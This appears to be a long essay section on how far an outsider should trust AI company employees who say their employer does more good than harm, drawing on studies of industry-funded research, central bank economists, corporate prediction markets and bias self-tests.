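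Even if every employee formed an honest opinion before applying, a poll of staff would be weak evidence of whether they were right. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 candidates would believe the company was net positive if it was, and 400 would believe so if it was not. With the same joining rates as before, believers would make up 94 percent of staff in the first case and 87 percent in the second. Praise from a randomly chosen employee would therefore be almost no evidence that the company was net positive, because it would be only 1.08 times as likely in the first case as in the second. Criticism would be stronger evidence, since critics would be about twice as common on the staff of a company that was not net positive.

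The engineer's honest endorsement is stronger evidence to a friend who knew her before she applied than it is to the stranger. The friend would have heard her opinion whether or not she took the job, so the company's hiring did not filter what he heard. For him, her endorsement has a ratio of 600 to 400, or 1.5.

If she came to her belief after taking the job, Worsnip's argument for self-doubt applies to her, and the experiments that assigned people to sides at random make that argument harder to dismiss. But she may also have learned something at work that justified the change.

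### When the hope of a job comes first

Some people acquire a stake before any company hires them. A student might decide at 20 that she wants to work at a frontier AI company. For two years she reads mostly what its staff write, practises explaining why its work matters, and comes to believe that it does, and then the company hires her. A survey on the day she applied would have counted her as a believer, so her case would look like selection. But she wanted the job before she held the belief, just as the advisors knew their commission before they compared the investments.

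A candidate can have a more direct stake in her views than an employee does, because if interviewers ask about them, an offer may depend on her answer. She could pretend to agree, but she will probably sound more convincing if she has persuaded herself, as participants in the intelligence-test experiment did.

Suppose 100 of the 400 believers in the example formed their opinion only after they began hoping for a job. These 100 are the keenest candidates, so 80 of them join, along with 120 of the other 300. The staff still consists of 200 believers and 30 doubters. But 80 of the 200 believers on staff may owe their opinion partly to the prospect of the job, even though none changed their mind after joining. Some of the 80 may have studied the question more carefully because they were thinking of working on it.

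The relevant date is therefore when a person first had something to gain, which may be long before they signed a contract. For example, what Holden Karnofsky wrote about AI risk when he was married to Anthropic's president but did not yet work there does not show what he believed before he had a stake.

### The heart researchers whom drug companies chose

In medicine, selection alone may have misled a whole field. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how cardiologists in the late 1970s disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown of Harvard had suggested that suppressing them might prevent heart attacks, but he warned that the drugs could make some patients worse. His group judged a drug by whether patients survived, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and measured whether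 a drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

Drug companies sought out researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. The companies arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, and his quicker measure gradually became standard, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

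Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth recommended the same methods in 1986, when he had industry funding, as he had in 1978. Winkle also had funding, but he changed his mind after noticing potentially deadly side effects. He began stricter studies, and the companies cancelled his contracts. The companies then funded people who hadn't changed their minds, and those people published more, wrote textbooks and advised the regulator. Morganroth's consistency is good evidence that the companies did not give him his opinion. It is weaker evidence that their money had no effect on him, since the money might have made him slower to notice the side effects.

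Holman and Bruner ruled out any such effect by simulating researchers whom money could not influence. Twenty researchers choose between a drug that works 45 percent of the time and no treatment, which works 50 percent of the time. In each round, they test whichever option they think is better, then update their opinions based on their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. Their methods differ, so the drug looks better than it is to some and worse to others. Occasionally one leaves, and a newcomer learns the methods of someone already in the field, most often someone productive.

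A company then pays for extra trials by anyone whose methods make the drug look more than 3 percentage points better than it is. A researcher who would otherwise run 75 trials a round might now run 175, which makes her more than twice as likely to train the next newcomer as an unfunded colleague still running 75. The funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made it less likely still. If everyone used the same methods, the company had nobody to favour, so its money made no difference.

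Grants from a neutral agency did not necessarily help. When the agency rewarded productivity, it gave more money to the researchers the company had already made productive, and the community became even less reliable. It did better when it ignored the trials the company had paid for.

In this simulation the company knows from the start which researchers' methods will favour its drug. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that no real company could know this, so in their simulation the company has to learn it from the results of the researchers it funds. The company still drew the field towards the wrong answer, and did so more easily when the researchers' methods varied more. Adding a funder that chose researchers at random counteracted much of the effect. Both simulations use invented numbers, so they can't show how common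 the problem is, but they do show that it can arise without anyone being corrupt.

An AI company could shift the wider debate about AI in the same way. If it hires researchers who already think frontier AI can be made safe, and gives them more computing power and a larger audience than a university would, their opinion will become more prominent even though nobody adopted it for money.

### Sponsored trials

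The evidence that sponsors get more favourable research extends well beyond the heart drugs. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. It found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rates the evidence for the first figure as moderate in quality and for the second as low.

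This suggests a smaller discount than the comparison of cancer-drug reports that Goldman cites. In that comparison, 62 percent of independent studies were favourable. Multiplying that by 1.34 gives 83 percent, so the unfavourable share falls from 38 to 17 percent. In the simple model of endorsements, the chance that a stake settles the answer is then about 55 percent instead of 87, and an endorsement would raise the friend's confidence from 50 percent to about 59.

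The cause could still be selection, belief change or neither, because the reviewers compared studies and did not follow the same researchers before and after a company funded them. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard checks for bias, and did better at keeping people from knowing who had received which treatment. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto list choices that such checks can miss, such as testing a drug against a poor alternative or leaving negative results unpublished.

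Cochrane also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies. This suggests a difference in how researchers interpreted their findings, but a researcher the company picked for his enthusiasm might overstate a result as readily as one its money had swayed.

### Economists who judge their own central bank

Central bank economists resemble AI company staff more closely than these medical researchers do, because they are salaried employees who assess what their own institution does. Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have often tried to stimulate the economy by buying large quantities of bonds and other assets, a policy called quantitative easing. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) collects 54 studies of the policy's effects in the United States, Britain and the euro area.

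On average, papers with at least one central bank author estimated that the policy raised output by 1.75 percent at its peak, compared with 1 percent in papers without one. All of the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic ones did. The central bankers also described their results in more positive language.

Fabo and colleagues then found 33 cases in which a central bank author stayed in central banking and had a job title that changed or came up for an update within five years of a paper. In these cases, authors who had reported larger effects on output tended to advance further, by about 0.6 of a rank for each standard deviation, where a full rank is the step from economist to senior economist. But estimates of the effect on inflation showed no such link, and the link for output was no longer significant when the researchers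 included authors with no recorded career update.

Fabo and colleagues do not claim that economists' estimates caused their promotions. Even if the estimates did, the economists might not have changed their minds to get promoted. A bank that promotes optimists will end up with optimistic senior staff even if each of them reported only what they would have found anyway. The gap between central bankers and academics was somewhat larger for papers with senior authors. That fits selective promotion as well as the explanation Fabo and colleagues favour, that senior people have more to gain from pleasing their superiors.

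The one exception Fabo and colleagues found is just as ambiguous. Leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, criticized quantitative easing, and its economists reported smaller effects on output than academics did. The economists may have been influenced by their bosses' opinions, or sceptics may have preferred to work there. The difference could also be chance, since only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output. Fabo and colleagues say that people with more faith in policy may choose central banks and sceptics universities, but that they have no evidence for or against this.

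If loyalty to their employer explained economists' optimism, they should be more optimistic about their own bank's programme than about another's. Fabo and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it, although few papers covered more than one programme. General faith in such policies would explain this better than loyalty would. Employees of AI companies could similarly be optimistic about frontier AI as a whole, and might have been before they chose an employer.

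Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, dispute the size of the gap, arguing that a few extreme estimates produce much of it. For asset purchases worth 1 percent of a country's annual output, the original method puts the gap at 0.16 percentage points of output. Two methods that give extreme results less weight put it at 0.06 and 0.02, both too small to distinguish from chance. They say the findings about language and careers hold up, but Fabo and colleagues, replying to an earlier version of the paper, said it had not retested the career finding.

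In that reply, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) defend the extreme estimates as the work of credible economists whom central bankers have often cited in speeches. They find that central bankers' estimates are higher across the whole range, though mostly not significantly. A paper's influence is no reason to think its estimate is correct, but it is a reason to count the paper when asking what central bankers conclude. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Weale and Wieladek wrote one of the 54 papers while working at the Bank of England. Three of the reply's four authors held central bank posts, so their criticism of central bank research went mildly against their own interest.

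### Who joins AI companies and who leaves

The Next Web mentions reports that Anthropic uses culture interviews to probe whether candidates fear AI enough, a practice that critics mock as cult-like. If the reports are right, Anthropic selects people who think AI is dangerous. This may also select people who think Anthropic does good, because someone who fears AI is unlikely to apply to a company that builds it unless she thinks the company makes things better. Such interviews would tend to produce the kind of staff that Coxon described at Anthropic, even if nobody changed their mind after joining.

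A company can also select for opinions without asking about them. Managers at any of the five companies might recruit through their employees' friends or prefer candidates who seem likely to fit in. People who think a company is reckless may never apply.

High pay works against this kind of selection. According to The Next Web, an unnamed source told Axios that Dario Amodei worries that new recruits are joining Anthropic for the money instead of the mission. In the example of 1,000 candidates, suppose better pay raised the share of doubters who join from 5 percent to 20 percent. The company would then have 200 believers and 120 doubters, so agreement would fall from 87 percent to 63 percent. But the doubters would also have more to lose by acting on their doubts. If a company raised its pay, attracted many more doubters and still found a few years later that nearly everyone agreed, selection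 in hiring would no longer explain the agreement.

Departures could change the mix of beliefs at a company without changing anyone's mind. A poll of OpenAI's staff today would miss Kokotajlo, and a poll of Anthropic's would miss Coxon, because both have left. Not everyone who leaves is a sceptic, since many researchers go straight to a rival. A sceptic may also leave without any pressure from management, because she is tired of arguing or feels that nobody listens.

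Selection continues inside a company, through who does which job. Suppose 100 engineers could carry out a risky release that needs only ten. If 90 refuse, managers can reassign them and go ahead with the ten who agree. If only a few people know about the risk, most of the others will never have the chance to refuse. A company could therefore act irresponsibly even if nearly all its employees were responsible. Refusals still matter, because they cause delays and may leave the work to less skilled staff. But the good character of the engineers her friend has met is weak evidence about what the company will do. For the same reason, he can call the company dangerous without accusing any of them of bad faith. Holman and Bruner similarly hope that people can discuss industry's influence on science without insulting scientists.

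### Records that could separate the two

To measure how much AI companies change minds, researchers need to know what people thought beforehand. Public writing shows this for a few employees, such as Carlsmith. Application essays are less reliable because candidates know who will read them. Researchers could do better by surveying doctoral students in machine learning before most of them have applied anywhere, then asking the same questions after some have joined AI companies and others have gone elsewhere. This would also catch some people whose opinions changed when they began hoping for a job.

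The surveys would have to follow individuals, including those who leave. At the company where agreement rose from 87 to 95 percent, only about half of the increase came from employees changing their minds. Someone who polled each year's employees without tracking individuals would see the whole increase and might credit all of it to persuasion.

People who turned down offers would make a useful comparison. Suppose that when the offers arrive, those who accept are 80 percent confident, on average, that the company is net positive, and those who decline are 50 percent confident. Three years later the averages are 86 and 48. Of the resulting 38-point gap, 30 points existed before anyone started work, and only 8 arose afterwards. Some of those 8 points could come from learning rather than bias. People who declined also have a reason to think they chose well, so their opinions may have moved too.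 Candidates the company narrowly rejected might be a better comparison in one respect, since they also wanted the job, though some will resent not getting it.

The engineer can look for a record of her own earlier views without waiting for such a study. Emails or notes from before she thought of applying are more reliable than her memory, which may have changed to fit what she believes now. Her friend may also remember what she used to say about the company.

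## What employees know that outsiders do not

The engineer's friend could discount her word too heavily. Her shares, her colleagues and the opinions she held before she joined could all have misled her, but she has also seen things that he can't. Staff at AI companies use new models before the public does. Some of them read test results that their employer never publishes, and some are present when a tester reports a problem a week before launch. An outsider who wants to know whether a company delays releases when its own tests go badly mostly has to ask people like these.

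That is a good reason to listen to employees about what happens inside their company. But whether the company is net positive also depends on what happens elsewhere.

### Taking "net positive" apart

Suppose the engineer means that the world is better off than if nobody had founded her company. She can judge only some parts of that claim better than her friend can.

| Part of the claim | What an employee may see | What an outsider may see | Employee's advantage |
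|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety practice | Unpublished tests, near misses, whether a bad result changed a decision | Published reports, incidents that become public | Large |
| Leaders' conduct | What leaders tell staff and how they decide under pressure | Public promises, lobbying, dealings with investors | Large, with gaps |
| Competitors' speed | Her own company's plans | Rivals' releases, spending and hiring | Doubtful |
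| Government policy | What the company wants and why | Bills, letters, legislators' accounts | Doubtful, except for policy staff |
| The world without the company | What the founders intended | How other firms behaved at the time | Doubtful |

An employee's inside knowledge depends on her job. An engineer who maintains billing software may know no more about tests for dangerous capabilities than someone who carefully reads the company's published reports.

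Most of the evidence about an AI company's competitors is held by the competitors themselves. The journalist Karen Hao has reported that DeepMind put more resources into large language models in response to OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, while Google's leaders held back until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. OpenAI's staff knew what they had released and why, but they weren't at the meetings where their rivals decided how to respond.

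On policy, outsiders can often read the same documents as employees. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and then said the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. One critic of the company thinks it was trying to weaken the bill. Anyone can compare Anthropic's letters with the bill's text, and a legislator's aide who negotiated the amendments probably knows more about their effect than most of Anthropic's researchers.

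Nobody, inside or outside a company, has observed what would have happened without it. Several of Anthropic's founders had earlier led the work at OpenAI on GPT-2 and GPT-3. By one critic's account, they expected another company to build such models soon if they didn't. The critic argues that no other company was ready to spend so much on them, and guesses that OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years. The founders know what they expected in 2019, but they can't infer from that what Google would have done.

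### Employees who bet on their own companies

Researchers in other industries have been able to check what employees knew, because some employees put money on it.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the price implies that the event has about a 70 percent chance of happening. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied markets that Google, Ford and Koch Industries ran for their own staff. At Google, 1,465 employees traded between 2005 and 2007 on questions such as how many people would be using Gmail at the end of the quarter. The prizes were worth $25 to $100 per active trader.

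The employee prediction markets made better forecasts than the companies' experts. Their average squared error, which penalizes large misses most, was about a quarter lower at Google and Ford and 8 or 9 percent lower at Koch. The Ford result rests on only 78 forecasts and could be due to chance. The experts were also insiders, often the manager of the product in question, so this is evidence that many employees together know more than one well-placed employee, not that employees know more than outsiders.

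Google's staff were also too optimistic, mainly about their own work. Traders priced contracts on projects finishing on time about 24 percentage points too high, after allowing for other pricing errors. Any optimism about product quality and demand was too small to distinguish from chance, and traders were somewhat too pessimistic about news from outside the company. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found almost no bias at Koch, where staff forecast things like commodity prices and elections.

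Some of Google's traders may have bet on success to impress their managers. But the prices of bets on good outcomes rose by 3 or 4 points around the time Google's shares rose 2 percent, and the effect soon faded. This looks more like a change in mood than a strategy or new information.

In Google's prediction markets, people who worked on a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet that it would succeed. Cowgill and Zitzewitz report in one place that these bets made no systematic profit or loss, and in another that they earned less than other people's bets. Longer-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more money, while new recruits were more optimistic. Over the two and a half years studied, the optimism largely disappeared from market prices, partly because experienced traders bet against it.

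These markets are therefore evidence of both knowledge and bias. They also suggest that if the friend wants to know whether a safety project will finish before a launch, an experienced colleague from another team could give him a better forecast than the people running it, who know the most but may be too hopeful. Cowgill had a stake in the research too, since he had helped to set up the markets while he worked at Google. The 2013 draft also reports excess optimism at Ford about which new car features would appeal to customers, but the abstract of the published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), mentions excess optimism only at Google.

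Employees' purchases of their own company's shares are evidence of knowledge alone. In slides for an early version of their study, Babenko and Sen (2010) point out that top managers have to disclose their trades and so might not act on what they know. The study looked instead at plans through which ordinary employees buy stock. NCEO's *New Research on ESPPs* describes that version as covering 460 companies, where employees put in about $1,630 each per year. The published paper, *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?* (Babenko and Sen, 2016), reports that the quarter of companies whose staff bought most outperformed the quarter whose staff bought least by 10 percent over the following year. The link was stronger at companies that outsiders find hard to assess. Heavier buying was also followed by faster sales growth and more innovation.

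Employees also reveal information about a company by joining or leaving it. *Information Dispersion across Employees and Stock Returns* reports that these moves among ordinary employees predict the company's stock returns, and that investors don't fully take them into account.

The employees may still have been biased. If staff everywhere overrated their own company by the same amount, the companies whose staff bought the most stock would still do best. So a difference between two companies' staff can be informative even when neither group's opinion is reliable on its own. If safety researchers at one AI company were much less happy with its testing than their counterparts at another, the friend could learn from the difference, provided the two companies hired similar people. But the stock purchases predicted profits and growth, and a company can grow quickly while doing harm.

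### Bankers who bought houses before the crash

Before the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage specialists at banks faced a question more like whether an AI company does more good than harm. They packaged home loans into securities or invested in those securities, and understood them better than almost anyone. But whether house prices would collapse across the country depended on what thousands of lenders, investors and buyers were doing at once.

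*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used property records to test whether these specialists saw the crash coming. It compared 400 mid-level managers from the guest list of the industry's main conference in 2006 with 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who worked outside property law. Managers who expected a crash should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least not bought more.

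They sold no more than the others did, except from 2007 onwards, when they sold slightly more often. Cheng and colleagues found signs that this was because some had lost their jobs. In 2005 they bought 12 second homes or more expensive replacements for every 100 homeowners among them, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers, although the gap with the lawyers could be due to chance. By the end of 2010 their purchases and sales had left them about 3 percentage points further behind the analysts than if both groups had kept the homes they owned in 2000.

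People who worked for sellers of mortgage securities did 6 points worse with their own homes, on the same measure, than people who worked for the investors buying those securities. The sellers' employees had more reason to believe in the product, so this fits motivated reasoning, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Cheng and colleagues caution that the managers could have protected themselves through investments that don't appear in property records, and that even someone who weighed all the evidence rationally might have missed the bubble. The study does show that expertise in one part of a system gave these managers no visible advantage in predicting how the whole system would behave.

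An AI researcher who knows how her company tests a model could be similarly mistaken about whether its releases are making the whole industry move too fast. She also can't show what she expects as clearly as the managers did, because she can't buy anything that pays off only if her company turns out to have been good for the world.

### What the scientists knew and the company denied

Sometimes employees get the answer right and outsiders don't hear it from the company. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected all 16 known projections of global temperature that the oil company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, in seven internal memos and five scientific papers. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were consistent with the warming that followed, depending on the method of comparison. On average the scientists projected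 0.20°C of warming per decade, in line with the projections of academic and government researchers.

The scientists worked for a company that stood to lose a great deal if people acted on such projections, yet their work shows no sign of a bias towards less warming. According to Supran and colleagues, however, the company's public statements exaggerated the uncertainty and disparaged climate models like the ones its own staff were using. ExxonMobil has denied that it hid what it knew. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares, so they have a stake in the dispute too. But anyone can check the projections against the temperature record.

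The scientists were accurate, but this gave them no advantage over outside experts, who had independently reached much the same figures. An outsider in 1985 could have learned as much from academic papers. He would have been misled if he had relied on the company's spokesmen to learn what its scientists thought.

Managers may also stop employees from pooling bad news. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had an internal prediction market closed or restricted after it forecast trouble for a project. One of those projects became a famous failure. Google's leaders responded better to one such forecast. After traders had correctly bet for several quarters that the company would fail to fill a senior post, an executive joked to the staff about their "lack of brown-nosing", and the company changed its search and filled the post. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction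 Markets at Google* calls companies' overall record with such markets mixed.

### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, including security measures and instructions that could help someone misuse a model. Companies listed on a stock market also have to be careful with information that could affect their share price. Google, for example, ran no internal prediction markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, because the results could have amounted to inside information. An employee may therefore be able to tell her friend that her company's testing is sound but not be free to tell him why.

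A non-disparagement agreement goes further, because it can stop a person from criticizing a company even when the criticism rests on public facts. Kokotajlo refused to sign one when he left OpenAI. In May 2024 journalists revealed that the agreement had no end date and forbade people to mention that it existed. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to departing employees' equity, and that the company had never carried it out. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreement unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The company said its policies protected employees' right to do so.

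Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. After the news about OpenAI, one of Anthropic's founders said the company was dropping the terms and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. The founder also said the company regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose the terms. A critic disputes that the agreements were unclear, citing former employees who say the wording was explicit.

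SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at companies that develop frontier models. These companies may not punish employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks if they report, to the authorities or within the company, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. Regulators may learn more as a result, but the protection does not cover what employees tell journalists or friends.

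Restrictions like these make employees' silence harder to interpret. Suppose the friend thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company is hiding a serious safety failure, and that if it is, ten employees know. If each independently had a 5 percent chance of speaking out, there would be a 60 percent chance that nobody did, so hearing nothing should lower his estimate only to 13 percent. If each had a 20 percent chance, hearing nothing should lower it to below 3 percent. A company with nothing to hide therefore benefits from letting its staff talk, because outsiders can then treat their silence as evidence that nothing is being hidden.

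### When staff may have the wrong information

An employee can also honestly repeat something false that she heard from her managers. One critic, in an openly hostile account that relies partly on unnamed sources, argues that Anthropic's leaders have misled investors and staff. The main example is a promise that the company may not have made. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from talking to Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. At least two other people got the same impression, and the critic says that prospective employees did too. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said advanced the frontier.

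Some Anthropic employees replied that this was never an explicit commitment and was closer to a description of the company's priorities at the time. If they are right, the leaders broke no promise, but people who joined because they thought there was one were still mistaken about their employer. A second critic lists several possible explanations, from listeners reading too much into a remark to a deliberate lie. The critic thinks even careless wording would be serious from someone raising so much money to build a dangerous technology. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

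The first critic also cites a 2023 statement in which Anthropic said it would act as though AI might be extremely hard to make safe until it had good evidence otherwise, and would sound the alarm if AI did prove that hard to make safe. The critic complains that the company never said what evidence would lead it to sound the alarm. Amodei's signature on the July 2026 letter about slowing AI development is a partial answer, though the letter didn't set a threshold for that evidence either.

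Employees told the second critic that Amodei takes probing questions from staff, which outsiders rarely get to ask, and answers them convincingly. But a convincing answer is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest leader would have given a less convincing one, and people who raise billions of dollars tend to be persuasive. Staff could learn more by writing down what their leaders say and comparing it two years later with what the company did.

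In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave unless he returned, although the directors had given them little explanation. He was back within days, and a law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that his conduct had not required it. The employees may have been right to support him, but few of them had seen how he treated the board, so their near-unanimity was weak evidence about it.

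### Weighting testimony part by part

For each part of the engineer's claim, the friend can ask what she could have observed. If she saw something herself, he should give her word substantial weight, even after discounting it for her stake. If she is repeating her managers or guessing about other companies, he should treat her opinion like that of any other intelligent person with a stake in the answer.

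In the simple model of endorsements, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an employee's stake in her company determines what she says. If her honest judgment about tests she ran herself is right 95 percent of the time, her praise for them should raise an outsider's confidence in them from 50 to 65 percent. If her honest judgment about what rivals would have done is right only 60 percent of the time, her opinion on that should raise his confidence in it from 50 to only 53 percent.

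Evidence from Google's internal prediction markets suggests that an employee's report that a test took place deserves more trust than her forecast that her own team will solve a problem on time. Employees who traded in those markets were most biased about whether they would finish their own projects. Bad news from an employee about her own team also deserves more weight than good news, because reporting it goes against her interest.

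The engineer's inside knowledge may still do little to settle whether the company is net positive. Suppose her friend scores the company's effect on the world in points, and his estimate could be off by about 4 points for its own safety work and 10 for its effect on the AI race. If the two errors are independent, his uncertainty about the total is √(4² + 10²), or about 10.8 points. If the engineer's testimony cut the first error from 4 points to 1, that uncertainty would fall only to about 10.

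By the same rule, the friend can accept part of what a person says and doubt the rest. Coxon's statement that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety is good evidence in its favour, because he was well placed to notice and was criticizing the company at the time. His prediction that companies would cut corners is about the future, so the friend can assess it only as an argument. Hubinger leads part of Anthropic's safety work, so his doubts about its progress deserve a lot of weight. Carlsmith can't observe an industry without Anthropic, so the friend can judge his view on that question only by the reasons he gives.

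## Asking what one would conclude if paid differently

The engineer's friend can judge how much to trust each part of what she says, but the engineer has to decide for herself whether to keep working at the company. People in her position often test their beliefs by imagining that someone else pays them and asking whether they would still think the same.

She could mean two things by this. She might be predicting what she would believe today if she had taken a university job three years ago instead of joining the company. Or she might be asking how she would judge the evidence she has now if she sold her shares and moved to the university tomorrow.

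### A prediction and a reassessment

Suppose an AI company employee is 80 percent confident that the world is better off because her company exists. She predicts that if she had spent the past three years as a university lecturer instead, she would be only 55 percent confident. Her prediction implies that her confidence depends on her job, but the job may have influenced her by giving her evidence. For example, she has seen managers postpone a launch after a bad test, which she would never have heard about as a lecturer.

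Next she imagines a lecturer who knows everything she knows, and thinks he would be 70 percent confident. A "no" is more worrying here, because the evidence is the same and the answer still differs. Her extra knowledge explains 15 of the 25 points between her confidence and that of the lecturer she might have been. The other 10 must come from her pay, her colleagues or something else about her position. Nobody can judge their own thinking this precisely, but the subtraction shows why she needs to ask both questions.

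Even the 10 points don't prove that she is biased. She may have imagined the lecturer badly, by giving him the opinions she expects of academics or forgetting that he now knows about the postponed launch. If his friends and reputation depended on criticizing AI companies, the gap could come from his bias instead of hers. She would do better to imagine someone who loses nothing by either answer. The 15 points could also mislead her, even though they come from evidence, since managers may tell staff about every launch they postpone and none that they should have postponed but didn't.

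A "yes" can mislead her too. If the argument about the careless rival seems sound to her, she will easily assume that she would find it sound wherever she worked, even if her job is what convinced her.

### Galef's tests and the reversal test

Julia Galef, who co-founded an organization that runs workshops on clear thinking, recommends several thought experiments of this kind in her book *The Scout Mindset*. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef’s ‘The Scout Mindset’* (2022) describes six, including the selective skeptic test, which Galef applied to her own research. She had found a study suggesting that people who defend their beliefs like soldiers are more successful, which contradicted her book's argument, and she found plenty of flaws in its methods. Then she asked what she would have done if it had reached the opposite conclusion, and realized she would have looked for a place to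 cite it. She went back over the studies she had planned to use and dropped most of them.

This test involves reassessing a single piece of evidence, which is easier than imagining another career because the study's methods stay the same and only the result changes. The engineer could adapt this test and some of Galef's others to her own case.

| Test | The engineer's question | A harmless reason for a changed answer |
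|---|---|---|
| Selective skeptic | Would I trust this reassuring safety report if it had found the opposite? | The opposite result would have conflicted with other good evidence |
| Conformity | If the colleague I most respect gave up this view, would I keep it? | His agreement was some evidence for it |
| Status quo | If I worked elsewhere, would I apply for my present job? | Changing jobs is costly |
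| Double standard | Would I accept this argument from a rival's employee? | The two companies behave differently |

Econlib's *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses* mentions another test, the outsider test, for someone deciding whether to continue a project or quit. The engineer would imagine that a stranger had just taken over her position and ask what the stranger would do. Like the status quo test, this is better suited to deciding whether to stay than to judging the company. Carlsmith also treats these as separate questions.

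Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* suggests that an opinion that survives such a test is probably honest, and that one that changes probably came from bias. The reviewer also allows for some harmless changes, since people can reasonably demand more evidence for a surprising claim. He would believe a friend who said she saw a coyote in the California hills, but he would doubt her if she said it was a polar bear. The engineer should be careful with this excuse, because if her job has shaped what she finds surprising, she could use a biased belief to dismiss the evidence against it.

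In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a test for status quo bias, an unjustified preference for keeping things as they are. The test doesn't require anyone to imagine being a different person. They used it on people who thought that raising human intelligence would do harm. Someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad has to say whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they say yes, they should explain why the present level happens to be better than the levels on either side, since few levels can be.

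Suppose the engineer says that testing each model for three more months would do harm, because a rival would pull ahead. Her friend could ask whether testing for three months less would do good. If she thinks that would do harm too, she has to explain why her company has settled on the best amount of testing. She may be able to, since Bostrom and Ord accept that the disruption of changing, or the risk of making things much worse, can justify leaving things alone.

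She might also reply that competition has forced the company to find the right balance. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar argument, that evolution may have given people the best level of intelligence. They answer, in part, that evolution selects for reproduction rather than for what makes lives go well. Competition could likewise have led the company to do the amount of testing that keeps it in the lead, which may not be what is best for the world.

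The reversal test only shifts the burden of proof, and it may not detect bias from a stake. An engineer whose shares would rise in value with faster releases could pass it by saying the company should test less. The test also doesn't fit the question of whether the company should have existed, because existence can't be slightly increased or decreased.

### Why an imagined judge is not independent

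The lecturer the engineer imagines has only the evidence she collected while working for the company. If she stopped reading critics when she found a reply she liked, he hasn't read the rest either. In the mock lawsuit, students who learned their side before reading the file disagreed more about the likely award than students who learned it afterwards. If the stake has already affected what she read and remembers, imagining that it's gone won't undo the effect.

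She also has to imagine the lecturer's judgment using the same reasoning she is trying to check, whereas Vavova's principle requires reasons independent of it. The lecturer may therefore agree with her only because she is the one imagining his answer.

Research on the bias blind spot suggests that people who ask themselves this question are too ready to conclude that their pay hasn't biased them. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, described various biases to 1,057 people in two online experiments. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they showed each bias and how much the average participant did. On average, they rated themselves 4.2 and others 4.7 in the first experiment, and themselves 4.4 and others 4.8 in the second. If they had all judged accurately, the two averages would have matched, because they were comparing themselves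 with the average of their own group.

People do admit to some self-interest. Of the 14 biases in the first experiment, participants gave the highest average ratings, 5.1 for other people and 4.7 for themselves, to judging political candidates by whether their policies would benefit oneself. So the engineer may readily admit that her pay could affect her and still underestimate how much it does.

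Intelligence didn't protect people much either. Participants who did better on a reasoning test had slightly larger blind spots. In the second experiment, they were less prone to some errors, such as letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate, but no less prone to taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances.

The blind spot itself has replicated well. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original 2002 experiments in three preregistered studies with 969 participants. People again rated themselves as less susceptible to bias than others. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, gives the difference as about one standard deviation but lists the outcome as mixed. Participants also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings than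 others, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation that the original researchers had not found. Part of the blind spot may therefore be a general habit of rating oneself favourably.

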